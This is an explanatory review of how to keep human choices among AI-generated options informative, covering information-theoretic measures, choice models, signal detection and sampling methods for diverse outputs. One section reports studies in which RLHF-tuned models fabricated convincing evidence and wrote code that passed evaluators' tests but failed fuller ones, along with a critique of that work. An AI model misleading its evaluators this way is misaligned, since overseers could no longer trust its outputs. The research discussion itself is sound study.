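# Keeping human choice among AI-generated options informative: sampling and interface designs, and how well they work

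## What makes a choice among AI options informative

Many AI systems produce several outputs for one request and let a person choose among them. Chat assistants offer alternative replies, coding tools propose alternative edits, and the companies that build language models pay people to compare answers, then train the next model on the comparisons. People expect the human choice to steer the result toward what the person wants and to keep bad options out. Whether it does either depends on which options the system offered and how much the person could see.

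Suppose an insurer has refused someone's claim for water damage, and they ask a language model for an appeal letter. It returns four drafts, and they pick the third. The model is the *generator*, the four drafts together are the *menu*, and the person who picks is the *selector*. An onlooker might hope to learn from the pick what the selector wants, such as a firm letter over a conciliatory one, or which draft is best, meaning most likely to win the appeal. A pick can easily be good evidence of the first but not the second. If draft three is the only firm letter on the menu, picking it is good evidence that the selector wants a firm letter. But the draft may also cite a deadline that appears nowhere in the policy, and a selector who never checked the policy wouldn't know to reject it.

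A choice is *informative* if the selector would probably have picked a different option had their preferences, or the quality of the options, been different.

### Counting the bits

Information theory puts a number on this. Let T be the unknown (the selector's taste, or the identity of the best draft) and P the pick. The mutual information between them is

I(T; P) = H(T) − H(T | P)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula takes the uncertainty about T before the pick and subtracts the average uncertainty that remains after it.

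A pick from N options has N possible outcomes, so it carries at most log2(N) bits, which is one bit for two options and two bits for four. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to argue for asking people richer questions. A yes-or-no label yields at most one bit, and having the annotator also select one item from a set of four adds up to two more. In the paper's word-sentiment task, with simulated annotators built from crowdsourced data, a classifier needed 1,310 plain labels to reach 75% accuracy. It needed 468 interactions when each one included a selection from four words, and 191 when the annotator ranked all four. People take about 4.4 seconds to give a label, 6.5 to make a selection and 17.3 to rank, so reaching 75% accuracy would take roughly 95 minutes with plain labels, 51 with selections and 55 with rankings.

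However, an algorithm had chosen the words in those sets to be as informative as possible. The most information a pick can give depends only on the number of options, and a real pick can give much less.

Suppose the selector with the insurance claim wants either a firm letter or a conciliatory one, and the two are equally likely beforehand, so there is one bit to learn. If the menu holds four near-identical drafts, the selector's pick follows the same pattern under either taste, so the odds stay even and the pick carries 0 bits. If the menu instead holds one firm draft and one conciliatory draft, and the selector takes the one that matches their taste 90% of the time, then after the pick one taste has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9·log2(0.9) − 0.1·log2(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so the pick carries about 0.53 bits. Adding two more firm drafts would raise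 the most a pick could carry to 2 bits but would add no information, because there was only one bit to learn.

The options also have to differ in a way that bears on the person's choice. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot system that learns a person's priorities by asking them to choose between two trajectories, such as two ways of carrying a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. The system searches for the pair that would give the most mutual information between the answer and those priorities. If the person is attending only to the mug's distance from a bystander, a pair that agrees on that distance "produces no information at all", however much the paths differ elsewhere. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports a similar result in a toy problem about an agent that prefers either apples or bananas. If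 the agent has stopped learning and its action has no influence on the outcome, an observer learns nothing from that action about which fruit it prefers.

A log of people's picks among identical options can look like evidence of a strong preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody gave position as a reason.

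Even a good pick of draft three from four drafts shows only that the selector prefers it to the other three, not how they rank those three, as *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) points out. It also doesn't show how good the selector thinks draft three is. A selector who dislikes all four drafts and takes the least bad one leaves the same record as a selector who loves draft three. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) contrasts comparisons with thumbs-up ratings, noting that a comparison has an unambiguous meaning but gives only relative information, so its usefulness depends heavily on which items the designer pairs.

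### How approval optimization flattens a choice

How reliably a selector takes the option they like better depends on how much better they like it. The usual model is the logit choice rule, which for two options goes by the name Bradley–Terry. It gives every option an appeal score u and sets the probability of picking option i at

P(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

with the sum running over the whole menu. For two options only the gap between the scores matters, and the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). With a gap of 2, the selector takes the more appealing option 88% of the time. With a gap of 0.2 it is 55%, hardly better than a coin. On a menu of four where one option leads three equal rivals, the same two gaps give 71% and 29%, against a chance rate of 25%.

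The information in a pick drops much faster than the pick rate. If two options are equally likely at the start to be the more appealing one, a pick that is right 88% of the time gives about 0.47 bits of information about which one it is. A pick that is right 55% of the time gives about 0.007 bits, some sixty-five times less. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of votes needed to detect a preference reliably, which is 2.63 divided by the square of the pick rate minus one half. By this rule, a pick rate of 88% requires 18 votes and a pick rate of 55% requires more than a thousand.

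Approval optimization, training or filtering a generator to produce outputs people tend to approve, makes the gaps between options on a menu smaller. The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the generator to score highly on the reward model. This removes drafts that would have scored badly, and tuned models also tend to vary less from one sample to the next, so the remaining drafts all have similar, high scores. Because the logit rule depends only on the gaps, choices among four similarly excellent drafts are as close to random as choices among four similarly poor ones.

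A very firm letter delights some people and appals others, so its average approval can be lower than that of a bland letter everyone finds acceptable. A generator tuned to average approval will therefore drift toward bland letters, and a person's choice among them will also reveal less about their taste.

Filtering after training has a similar effect. In best-of-N filtering, the system draws N candidates, scores each with a reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one, or the top few if it is filling a menu. As a rough calculation, if scores follow a bell curve, four unfiltered drafts span about 2.1 standard deviations on average from best to worst, while the top four out of 64 span only about 0.75. If one standard deviation counts as one unit of appeal, the selector would prefer the best draft to the worst about 89% of the time on the unfiltered menu but only about 68% on the filtered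 one, so the choice is less informative. The benefit is higher-scoring drafts, since even the weakest of the filtered four outscores roughly 94% of unfiltered drafts.

How well picking the highest-scoring candidate works depends on how accurate the scorer is. Wu trained reward models on human comparisons with a growing share of the labels swapped, then used each model to pick from up to 64 candidates on 200 prompts. When half the labels were swapped, which leaves pure noise, the scores the model gave its picks still rose with the number of candidates. But a reward model trained on clean labels rated those picks no better than random samples.

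Lee measured how votes split between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had a split no wider than 60–40, as did 14.2% of image comparisons and 41% of code comparisons in other datasets. The median Arena split was about 82–18, although Lee thinks pairs with a clear winner attract more votes. These comparisons are also between different models, and four drafts from a single model would probably be closer to each other.

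AI judges show the same pattern. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models chose between arguments that crowd workers had already rated. When a model settled on a winner, it was the higher-rated argument 55–57% of the time if the ratings were close and 93–95% if they were far apart.

However, an even split can reflect firm preferences rather than indifference, with half the voters wanting one option and half the other. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates lasting disagreement between people from noise in their answers, and one of the feedback channels it studies is asking the same person the same question twice. People with a firm preference will tend to repeat their answer, while indifferent people will often change it. A menu that splits a population evenly can therefore be highly informative about each person in it.

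The logit rule also assumes that the selector already has an appeal score for each option before being asked to choose. Wu gives some reason to doubt this. Fifty annotators compared pairs of AI answers and then justified their picks, but on some trials the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. The texts were unfamiliar and the annotators had no stake in them, so someone with a real need, such as a person with a flooded kitchen, might hold on to a preference better.

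### Equally good, or only equally good-looking

Choosing among four equally appealing drafts is harmless if they are also equally good and the selector has no preference, since any pick will do and there is nothing to learn from it. It does harm when the drafts differ in quality but still appeal equally to the selector.

A draft's appeal can be modeled as the sum of the quality the selector can perceive and surface features such as fluency, confidence and tidy structure. Optimizing for approval raises this sum. Everyone benefits when the easiest way to raise it is to improve the content. But when adding polish is easier, the draft with the invented deadline can become as appealing as the sound ones. The logit rule then predicts that each of the four drafts will be picked 25% of the time, just as it would if they were equally good, so no one can tell the two cases apart from the log of picks.

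In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators gave mostly positive scores to AI answers even when the content was biased, contradictory or out of date. Fluent, well-structured text encouraged them to fill gaps and resolve contradictions themselves, and they relied more on skimming and keyword matching than on checking. To tell whether options are equally good or just equally polished, someone has to know independently which ones are flawed. With that knowledge, researchers can use a standard method from psychology to measure how well the selector is choosing.

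### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory concerns people who must decide whether a signal is present. Here the signal is a flaw. Rejecting a flawed option counts as a *hit*, and rejecting a sound one counts as a *false alarm*. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A selector who rejects 80% of flawed drafts and 20% of sound ones has a d' of 0.84 − (−0.84), about 1.68. A selector who guesses has a d' of zero.

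The *criterion* is how much evidence of a flaw the selector needs before rejecting:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

In the example, c is zero, so the selector favors neither accepting nor rejecting drafts. A more trusting selector might reject 50% of flawed drafts and just under 5% of sound ones. The d' is again 1.68, but c rises to 0.84. This selector distinguishes sound drafts from flawed ones as well as the first does, but accepts half of the flawed ones.

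In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, in which researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. By the formulas above, d' is about 1.1 and c is about 0.7, so the experts had a moderate ability to detect errors and a clear tendency to accept outputs. They did not always act on the errors they caught, and revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with planted errors and 17% of the cases without.

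An overall accuracy figure combines reviewers' ability to tell correct work from incorrect work with their readiness to call work wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with AI reviewers in place of people. The reviewers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70% as the work came with longer accounts of the checks supposedly behind it. Their ability to tell correct from incorrect work, measured by d', stayed between about 2.2 and 2.7, but they became more suspicious and wrongly flagged 60% of correct work, up from 39%.

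With people, AI advice can push the threshold the other way. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 participants judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A correct "yes" counted as a hit, so a lower threshold (criterion) means saying yes on less evidence. Participants who saw an AI recommendation had a lower threshold than those who worked without AI, but neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d') differed significantly by condition. Participants who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, had about the same threshold as those working alone. Greater knowledge of the task was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the threshold, so expertise did not protect against the shift.

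A trusting criterion can be reasonable. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt them when it is less accurate. Low sensitivity is harder to justify, but it depends on more than the selector. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability and the interventions available. A generator that has learned to hide its errors lowers the selector's sensitivity (d'), even if the selector is just as careful.

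### Whether training on approval makes errors harder to see

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly and became the standard citation. It compared people's judgments of outputs from two small language models before and after RLHF. In the question-answering task, 35 evaluators hired through the freelancing site Upwork saw the model's answer and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The team sampled 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct judgments.

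RLHF raised evaluators' approval of outputs but barely changed correctness. On question answering with a task-specific reward model, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, and the share of wrong outputs they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a general reward model, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% and approval of wrong outputs from 46.7% to 70.2%. On programming, the increases were from 31.3% to 45.7% and from 29.6% to 47.9%. The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance on a two-way question. If about half the answers were right, greater willingness to approve answers could not explain this rate alone, because an evaluator who approved everything would be wrong only about half the time. Evaluators' sensitivity, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, must also have fallen.

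The outputs suggest how this happened. The tuned question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The tuned coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to write but failed the full set.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since cast serious doubt on this result. They found in the code that the question-answering model had trained on passages cut so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the passage at all. Neither model could learn to favour the truth, so they could only learn persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, used a newer base model and added step-by-step reasoning, RLHF raised accuracy from 49%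 to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model learned little but did not get worse, so the shortened passages alone do not explain the original finding. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that, in general, optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

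Wen's side replied on the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that truncation is common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the passage fairly represents a person with no time to read it. The second argument has some force, since many selectors lack that time. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice, and readers took it that way. Its percentages are best read as results for a judge who cannot check the answers, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

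Other studies found effects in the same direction. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to above 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, RLHF also increased all four forms of misleading language studied: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading with true statements). *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more AI answers as correct when the answers came with reasoning or an explanation. Wrong answers made up a very large share of those accepted when the explanation gave only arguments for the answer, and the smallest share when it gave arguments for and against together.

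In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a model tried to talk quiz-takers into particular answers. It was more persuasive than humans who had money at stake, raising the quiz-takers' accuracy when it argued for the right answer and lowering it when it argued for the wrong one. These experiments mostly showed people one answer at a time, so applying their results to a choice among four polished drafts requires an inference, though a fairly small one.

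The proposed remedies act at different points in this process. Diversity-promoting decoding draws outputs that differ in substance, so the selector's taste can affect the choice. Deliberate contrast makes the options differ on the particular question the selector needs to settle. A baseline option, such as a plain model sample, the status quo or "none of these", provides the fixed reference point that a relative comparison lacks. A commit-first design has the selector record a draft or judgment before seeing any AI output, so the menu cannot have shaped the recorded preference. Canary options contain a known flaw, and how often selectors reject them shows whether they are still noticing flaws. Sceptics argue that a strong enough search will find options that only look good, however the menu is designed, and that none of these measures is enough.

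## The case for sampling more varied options

One remedy is to change how the system samples its options rather than how the person chooses among them. Its supporters, mostly text-generation researchers, argue that near-identical options leave the person nothing to choose between, however carefully they read. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) describes the usual failure as outputs that differ in wording but not in substance. For the refused insurance claim, that would mean four letters that all politely request a second look in different words.

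The best argument for variety is that people often can't describe what they want but recognize it when they see it. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) gives the example of brainstorming a gift for a friend. The person can't name the right gift in advance but will recognize it if it is among the options, and a more varied set of options is more likely to include it.

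### How much models repeat themselves

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 responses from each tested model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot logs. It compared responses using embeddings, lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so offering options from several companies' models may add less variety than one would hope. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

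Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed these results and found them weaker than they look. Jiang compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But any two answers to the same request share a topic, a rough length and a tone. Schaeffer's group therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers do converge, but less than the original comparison suggested. Nobody knows how varied people's answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer's group tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written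 most of the submissions.

Counting ideas directly avoids the trouble with embeddings. Schaeffer's group used a language model to label 750 metaphors about time, written by 15 recent models, according to what each compared time to. Of the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. If a system filled menus of four by drawing at random from those responses, about 52% of the menus would contain only rivers. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so this is close to a worst case.

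### Why tuned models narrow

Training a language model on a huge body of text first produces a *base model*, which can continue a text in many ways. Developers then tune it in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Reinforcement learning usually comes last.

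*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked the loss of variety in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy of the model from every training stage. The study drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The version tuned for step-by-step reasoning lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in direct preference optimization (DPO), then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. The general instruction-following version lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same three stages. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety.

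*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO caused most of the loss of variety in earlier Olmo models. The Olmo 3 results suggest that the training data matter as much as the method. The reasoning version learned from examples written by only two other models, and its outputs already had little variety before DPO.

The wording, meanwhile, became more varied. On story prompts, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone choosing among four such stories after skimming them could easily think they differ more than they do.

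Some narrowing is just the removal of bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from narrowing among correct answers, using tasks whose answers can be checked. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among the correct outputs, compared with 38% on one programming test. Stories have no correct answer, but a model judge preferred the tuned models' less varied stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

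Human taste is part of the reason AI-generated options lack variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favor responses that the base model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly will have the same *typicality bias*.

A little algebra shows how strong the effect can be. The usual objective in reinforcement learning is the average reward minus a penalty, of weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. The best policy under that objective gives an output y the probability

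p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability and r is the reward. Suppose all the outputs are equally good but the reward contains a typicality bonus of b · log p₀(y). Then p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + b/β. If the starting model writes conciliatory, firm and humorous letters 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and b is twice β, the power is 3 and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. No annotator had to dislike the humorous letter for it to nearly vanish.

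*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that outputs can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset. It reports that supervised fine-tuning can bring outputs closer to the target whether they start out too varied or not varied enough.

### Scoring a set of outputs

Many of these studies report a *Vendi score*, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. For N outputs, compute the similarity of every pair, put the results in an N-by-N table K, and find the eigenvalues λ of K/N. The score is

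VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

which is the exponential of an entropy. It runs from 1, when all the outputs are identical, to N, when none has anything in common with another. Two pairs of identical letters, with the pairs unrelated, score exactly 2. Karouzos and colleagues found that the average score for 16 outputs fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 after tuning.

A Vendi score depends on how the researcher measures similarity. Four drafts score about 1.8 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8, and about 2.2 if every pair has a similarity of 0.7. Schaeffer's group found that different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.7, so four different ideas would count as only slightly more than two on that embedding. Vendi scores are therefore better for comparing methods on the same embedding than for counting ideas.

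Nonsense is also very diverse, so *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a response toward the diversity score only if its quality exceeds 95% of the average for ordinary sampling from the same model on the same prompt. For chat requests, a model judge decides yes or no whether a reasonable user would accept the response, so in practice the rule removes the responses the judge rejects.

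### Changing how the model draws its words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The oldest way to get more variety is to raise the *temperature* T, which replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). With two possible tokens, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2. But a higher temperature also makes wrong tokens more likely where only one token makes sense, and over hundreds of tokens these errors accumulate.

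Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G2*, measured the tradeoff between variety and quality on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many valid answers. Raising the temperature of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 1.3 increased the number of distinct answers in ten from 4.02 to 4.63 and lowered an automated quality score from 7.97 to 7.69. When Geng's group ran an open OpenAI model at an extreme temperature of 5, drawing each token from the twenty most likely, almost none of its stories passed the quality gate.

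Min-p sampling is meant to keep text coherent at high temperatures. It discards unlikely tokens, with a stricter cutoff when the model is confident. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of response pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 under min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that the method adds variety, because the human ratings its inventors collected show no advantage over ordinary samplers in diversity or quality.

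Diverse beam search, from 2018, is a variant of beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The diverse version divides the texts into groups and, at each step, favors continuations that differ from those in earlier groups. Peeperkorn and colleagues note that its results vary more than those of standard beam search, but that searching takes more computation than sampling. It also changes which outputs the model tends to produce, and Sato points out that it does not guarantee that the finished texts will differ.

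*Arithmetic sampling* avoids that distortion. Picture every possible output as a segment of a line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its probability. Ordinary sampling picks K points on the line independently, and several can land in the same segment. Arithmetic sampling picks one random point p and spaces the others evenly from it, wrapping around at the end of the line:

p_i = (p + (i − 1)/K) mod 1, for i = 1, …, K

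A uniformly random point shifted by a fixed amount is still uniformly random. Each output, taken alone, therefore has the same distribution as under ordinary sampling, so average quality doesn't change and only the relation between the outputs differs.

Even spacing also guarantees that an output of probability P appears at least once in K draws if K is at least 1/P. The output occupies a segment of length P, and the gaps between neighboring points are then no longer than that segment, so at least one point must land in it. For example, if the model answers "firm" 25% of the time when asked for a one-word tone for the appeal letter, four evenly spaced draws will always include "firm", while four independent draws will miss it 32% of the time.

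The guarantee is much weaker for longer texts and rarer answers. Any particular 300-word letter has a minuscule probability, so K would have to be enormous. Rare answers also stay rare, because evenly spaced sampling preserves the tuned model's narrow distribution. If the model produces "firm" only 5% of the time, "firm" appears on 20% of evenly spaced menus of four, compared with 18.5% of ordinary ones.

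The order of tokens along the line is usually arbitrary, so points spaced apart on it can still pick tokens with similar meanings. Sato gives the example of a small model naming a day when most people call home. Arithmetic sampling selected both "Christmas" and "christmas", because they lay far apart in the vocabulary, and then Halloween. Sato's method, DAST, rearranges the vocabulary so that tokens with similar meanings are neighbors, much as a traveling salesman plans a short route between cities. With DAST, the three answers began with "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother". The rearrangement takes less than four minutes per model and adds about two microseconds to drawing each token.

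Sato tested both methods on ProtoQA, which compares a model's answers with those of 100 people. When asked what people usually do before leaving for work, for example, 43 people said shower, 30 said breakfast and 7 said lock the door. With three answers per question and no credit for repeats, arithmetic sampling and DAST covered roughly 2 to 4 percentage points more of the human answers than independent sampling did. DAST added at most 0.33 points over plain arithmetic sampling. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and the answers were short, which suits the method.

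Ruan's method, G2, uses the earlier outputs to influence the next one. It runs the same model under three prompts. The first contains only the request, the second asks for an answer unlike the earlier ones, and the third asks for an answer similar to them. At each token, G2 takes the scores from the first prompt and adds a multiple of the difference between the second and the third, which raises the scores of tokens that would lead to a different answer. It does this only where the model is uncertain, so it doesn't change confident choices such as the end of a common phrase. On the Llama model, G2 increased the number of distinct answers in ten from 4.02 to 5.80, while the quality score fell slightly, from 7.97 to 7.79.

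That result may not carry over to other models. Zhang and colleagues ran G2 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and got 5.5 distinct answers in twenty, compared with 11.0 for ordinary sampling.

### Asking for variety

The simplest alternative is to ask for several different answers in one request, which is called *list prompting*. With this method, unlike with separate calls, the model's context includes the earlier answers when it writes the next one, so it can avoid repeating them.

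*Verbalized sampling* asks a model for several options and the probability of each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The system then picks one joke at random, weighted by those probabilities. The theory is that a tuned model that always gives the same joke when asked for one can still describe a wider range.

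Asking for probabilities seems to add little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. For example, with up to 50 answers per question, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 84% of the valid answers with the verbalized prompt and 90% with the plain one. Geng's group also found that list prompting did better on chat requests, but verbalized sampling did better on stories, where a single call has to produce several long texts.

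Other methods vary the instructions for each output. Zhang and colleagues had a model write a set of short outlines, each fixing a perspective, a tone and a focus, and then write one response from each outline. To check whether the outlines made a difference, they defined a transmission score,

T = I(Y; Z | X) / H(Z | X)

where X is the request, Z the outline and Y the output. This is the mutual information between outline and output as a share of the variation in the outlines. On chat requests T was 0.55 for outlines. For an earlier method that supplies a random string of characters as a "seed" it was 0.003, so the model was ignoring the string almost entirely.

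A model judge rated the diversity of the Qwen model's chat responses at 5.6 out of 10 with outlines, up from 2.1 without them, and quality did not fall. The number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench rose less, from 11.0 to 13.9 out of 20.

The language a model reasons in before it answers can also affect how varied its answers are. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had models think in one of 14 languages other than English and then answer in English. The share of distinct answers rose by about 5 to 8 percentage points on average compared with thinking in English, with little loss of quality.

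### Gacha Decoding

Gacha Decoding, named after vending machines that dispense random toys, goes furthest in moving the randomness out of the model. For each response, the system works through a loop:

1. The model lists the decisions that will shape the response, without making them.
2. For the first decision, the model lists distinct options.
3. An external random number generator picks one, each option being equally likely.
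4. The model lists options for the next decision, given the choices so far, and the generator picks again.
5. After the last decision, the model lists several overall approaches that fit the choices, the generator picks one, and the model writes the response.

The appeal letter can be simplified to three decisions (tone, main argument and request) with six options each, so that an ordinary die can choose among them. For tone, the model lists conciliatory, firm, formal, personal, brisk and indignant, and a roll of 2 selects firm. It then lists six arguments for a firm letter, and a roll of 1 selects the wording of the policy. Given both choices, it lists six requests, and a roll of 4 selects a written explanation of the refusal. The model then settles on an approach and writes that letter. Even if the lists were the same every time, a second run would have only a 1 in 216 chance of matching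 all three choices.

The dice matter because language models are poor at choosing at random. When Geng's group let Claude Opus 4.8, released by Anthropic in May 2026, pick from its own lists, it favored options near the middle, and the diversity score on chat requests fell from 10.6 to 5.3. Making the decisions in sequence also increased diversity. The score fell to 8.0 when each decision was sampled independently, and to 7.6 when complete plans were listed and one was picked.

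The table gives the results for Opus 4.8 on open-ended chat requests, with 256 responses per request, from the paper of October 2026.

| Method | Quality-gated Vendi score | Responses passing the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 79.5% |
| List prompting | 7.87 | 88.7% |
| Random personas | 5.54 | 93.8% |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.10 | 95.4% |
| Random-string seeds | 2.89 | 97.7% |
| Ordinary (direct) sampling | 1.84 | 94.8% |

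Gacha Decoding's diversity score is 7.1 times that of direct sampling. Simply asking for a list comes second, if the list length is chosen well (32 for chat). The gain over direct sampling was smaller on stories, where Gacha Decoding scored 11.84 and direct sampling 5.53. For stories, Geng's group had also specified for every method which features the diversity score would measure.

Across five Qwen models, those that followed instructions better tended to give more varied chat responses under Gacha Decoding but less varied ones under direct sampling. If that continues, better models will make varied menus easier to produce. However, Gacha Decoding requires more computation, since a chat response with four decisions takes about seven model calls.

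### Fixing the sampler or fixing the model

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change at generation time can restore the lost variety by itself. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) also argue that these changes cannot recover kinds of answer that a model's distribution no longer contains, and they propose training for diversity. For each prompt, their method samples a group of responses, computes the table L of similarities between them, and adds a multiple of log det(L) to the reward. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which falls from 1 for unrelated responses to about 0.1 at a similarity of 0.95 and zero for copies. The logarithm would be minus infinity for copies, so in practice they add an identity matrix to L to keep the term finite.

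The determinant has an advantage over the average distance between responses, because a model can maximize average distance by alternating between two very different answers. Chen's group showed this by asking models to recommend a city to visit. A model trained for reward alone kept naming the same city, one trained on average distance mostly named two, and one trained on the determinant gave the most varied answers.

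Still, the claim that generation-time changes can't be enough goes beyond the evidence. Karouzos and colleagues mainly tested switching off the model's reasoning, which restored none of the lost variety. They didn't ask for a list or vary the plan. Gacha Decoding's results suggest that tuned models can still produce many kinds of response but rarely do so unprompted. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the metaphors. Alternatives to the river already appear under the ordinary prompt, so a better prompt might bring them out more often.

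Chen's group is right about answers a model cannot produce, but such answers are probably rare for an appeal letter. The stronger argument for training is convenience. The current version of Jiang's paper treats sampling methods as an important part of the solution but notes that relying on them alone leaves users to find and configure them. As Schaeffer's group points out, a company could spare its users that work by building the prompts into its product. This is usually the only option for a designer who rents another company's model.

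### From 256 samples to a menu of four

Nearly all of this evidence concerns sets of outputs that no person chose from. The scores came from embeddings and model judges, and such scores can improve while the ideas stay the same. When Schaeffer's group reworded its prompts to ask for startling or unusual metaphors, every embedding measure of variety within a single model's outputs rose. The most common idea became less dominant, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change.

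The headline scores also come from sets of responses far larger than any menu. As a rough calculation, if we treat a Vendi score as a number of equally common kinds of response and draw four responses at random, the top score of 13.12 gives about 3.6 different kinds, list prompting's 7.87 gives 3.3, and direct sampling's 1.84 gives 1.8. On a menu of four, the sevenfold advantage over direct sampling therefore shrinks to about twofold, and the advantage over list prompting shrinks to less than 10%. Someone designing a menu could get most of the benefit by asking the model for four different answers.

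Failures matter more on a small menu. With Gacha Decoding, about one in five responses to chat requests failed the gate. If failures occurred at random, only 40% of four-option menus would have none, compared with 81% under direct sampling. The system could discard failures before showing the menu, as long as it doesn't then keep only the highest-scoring responses.

Jiang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for leaving the final choice to a person. They had each pair of responses judged by 25 people, who often disagreed about which was better. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on responses that divided people, even when overall quality was similar. An automated judge can't reliably pick the response that suits a particular person, so it is useful to show that person several.

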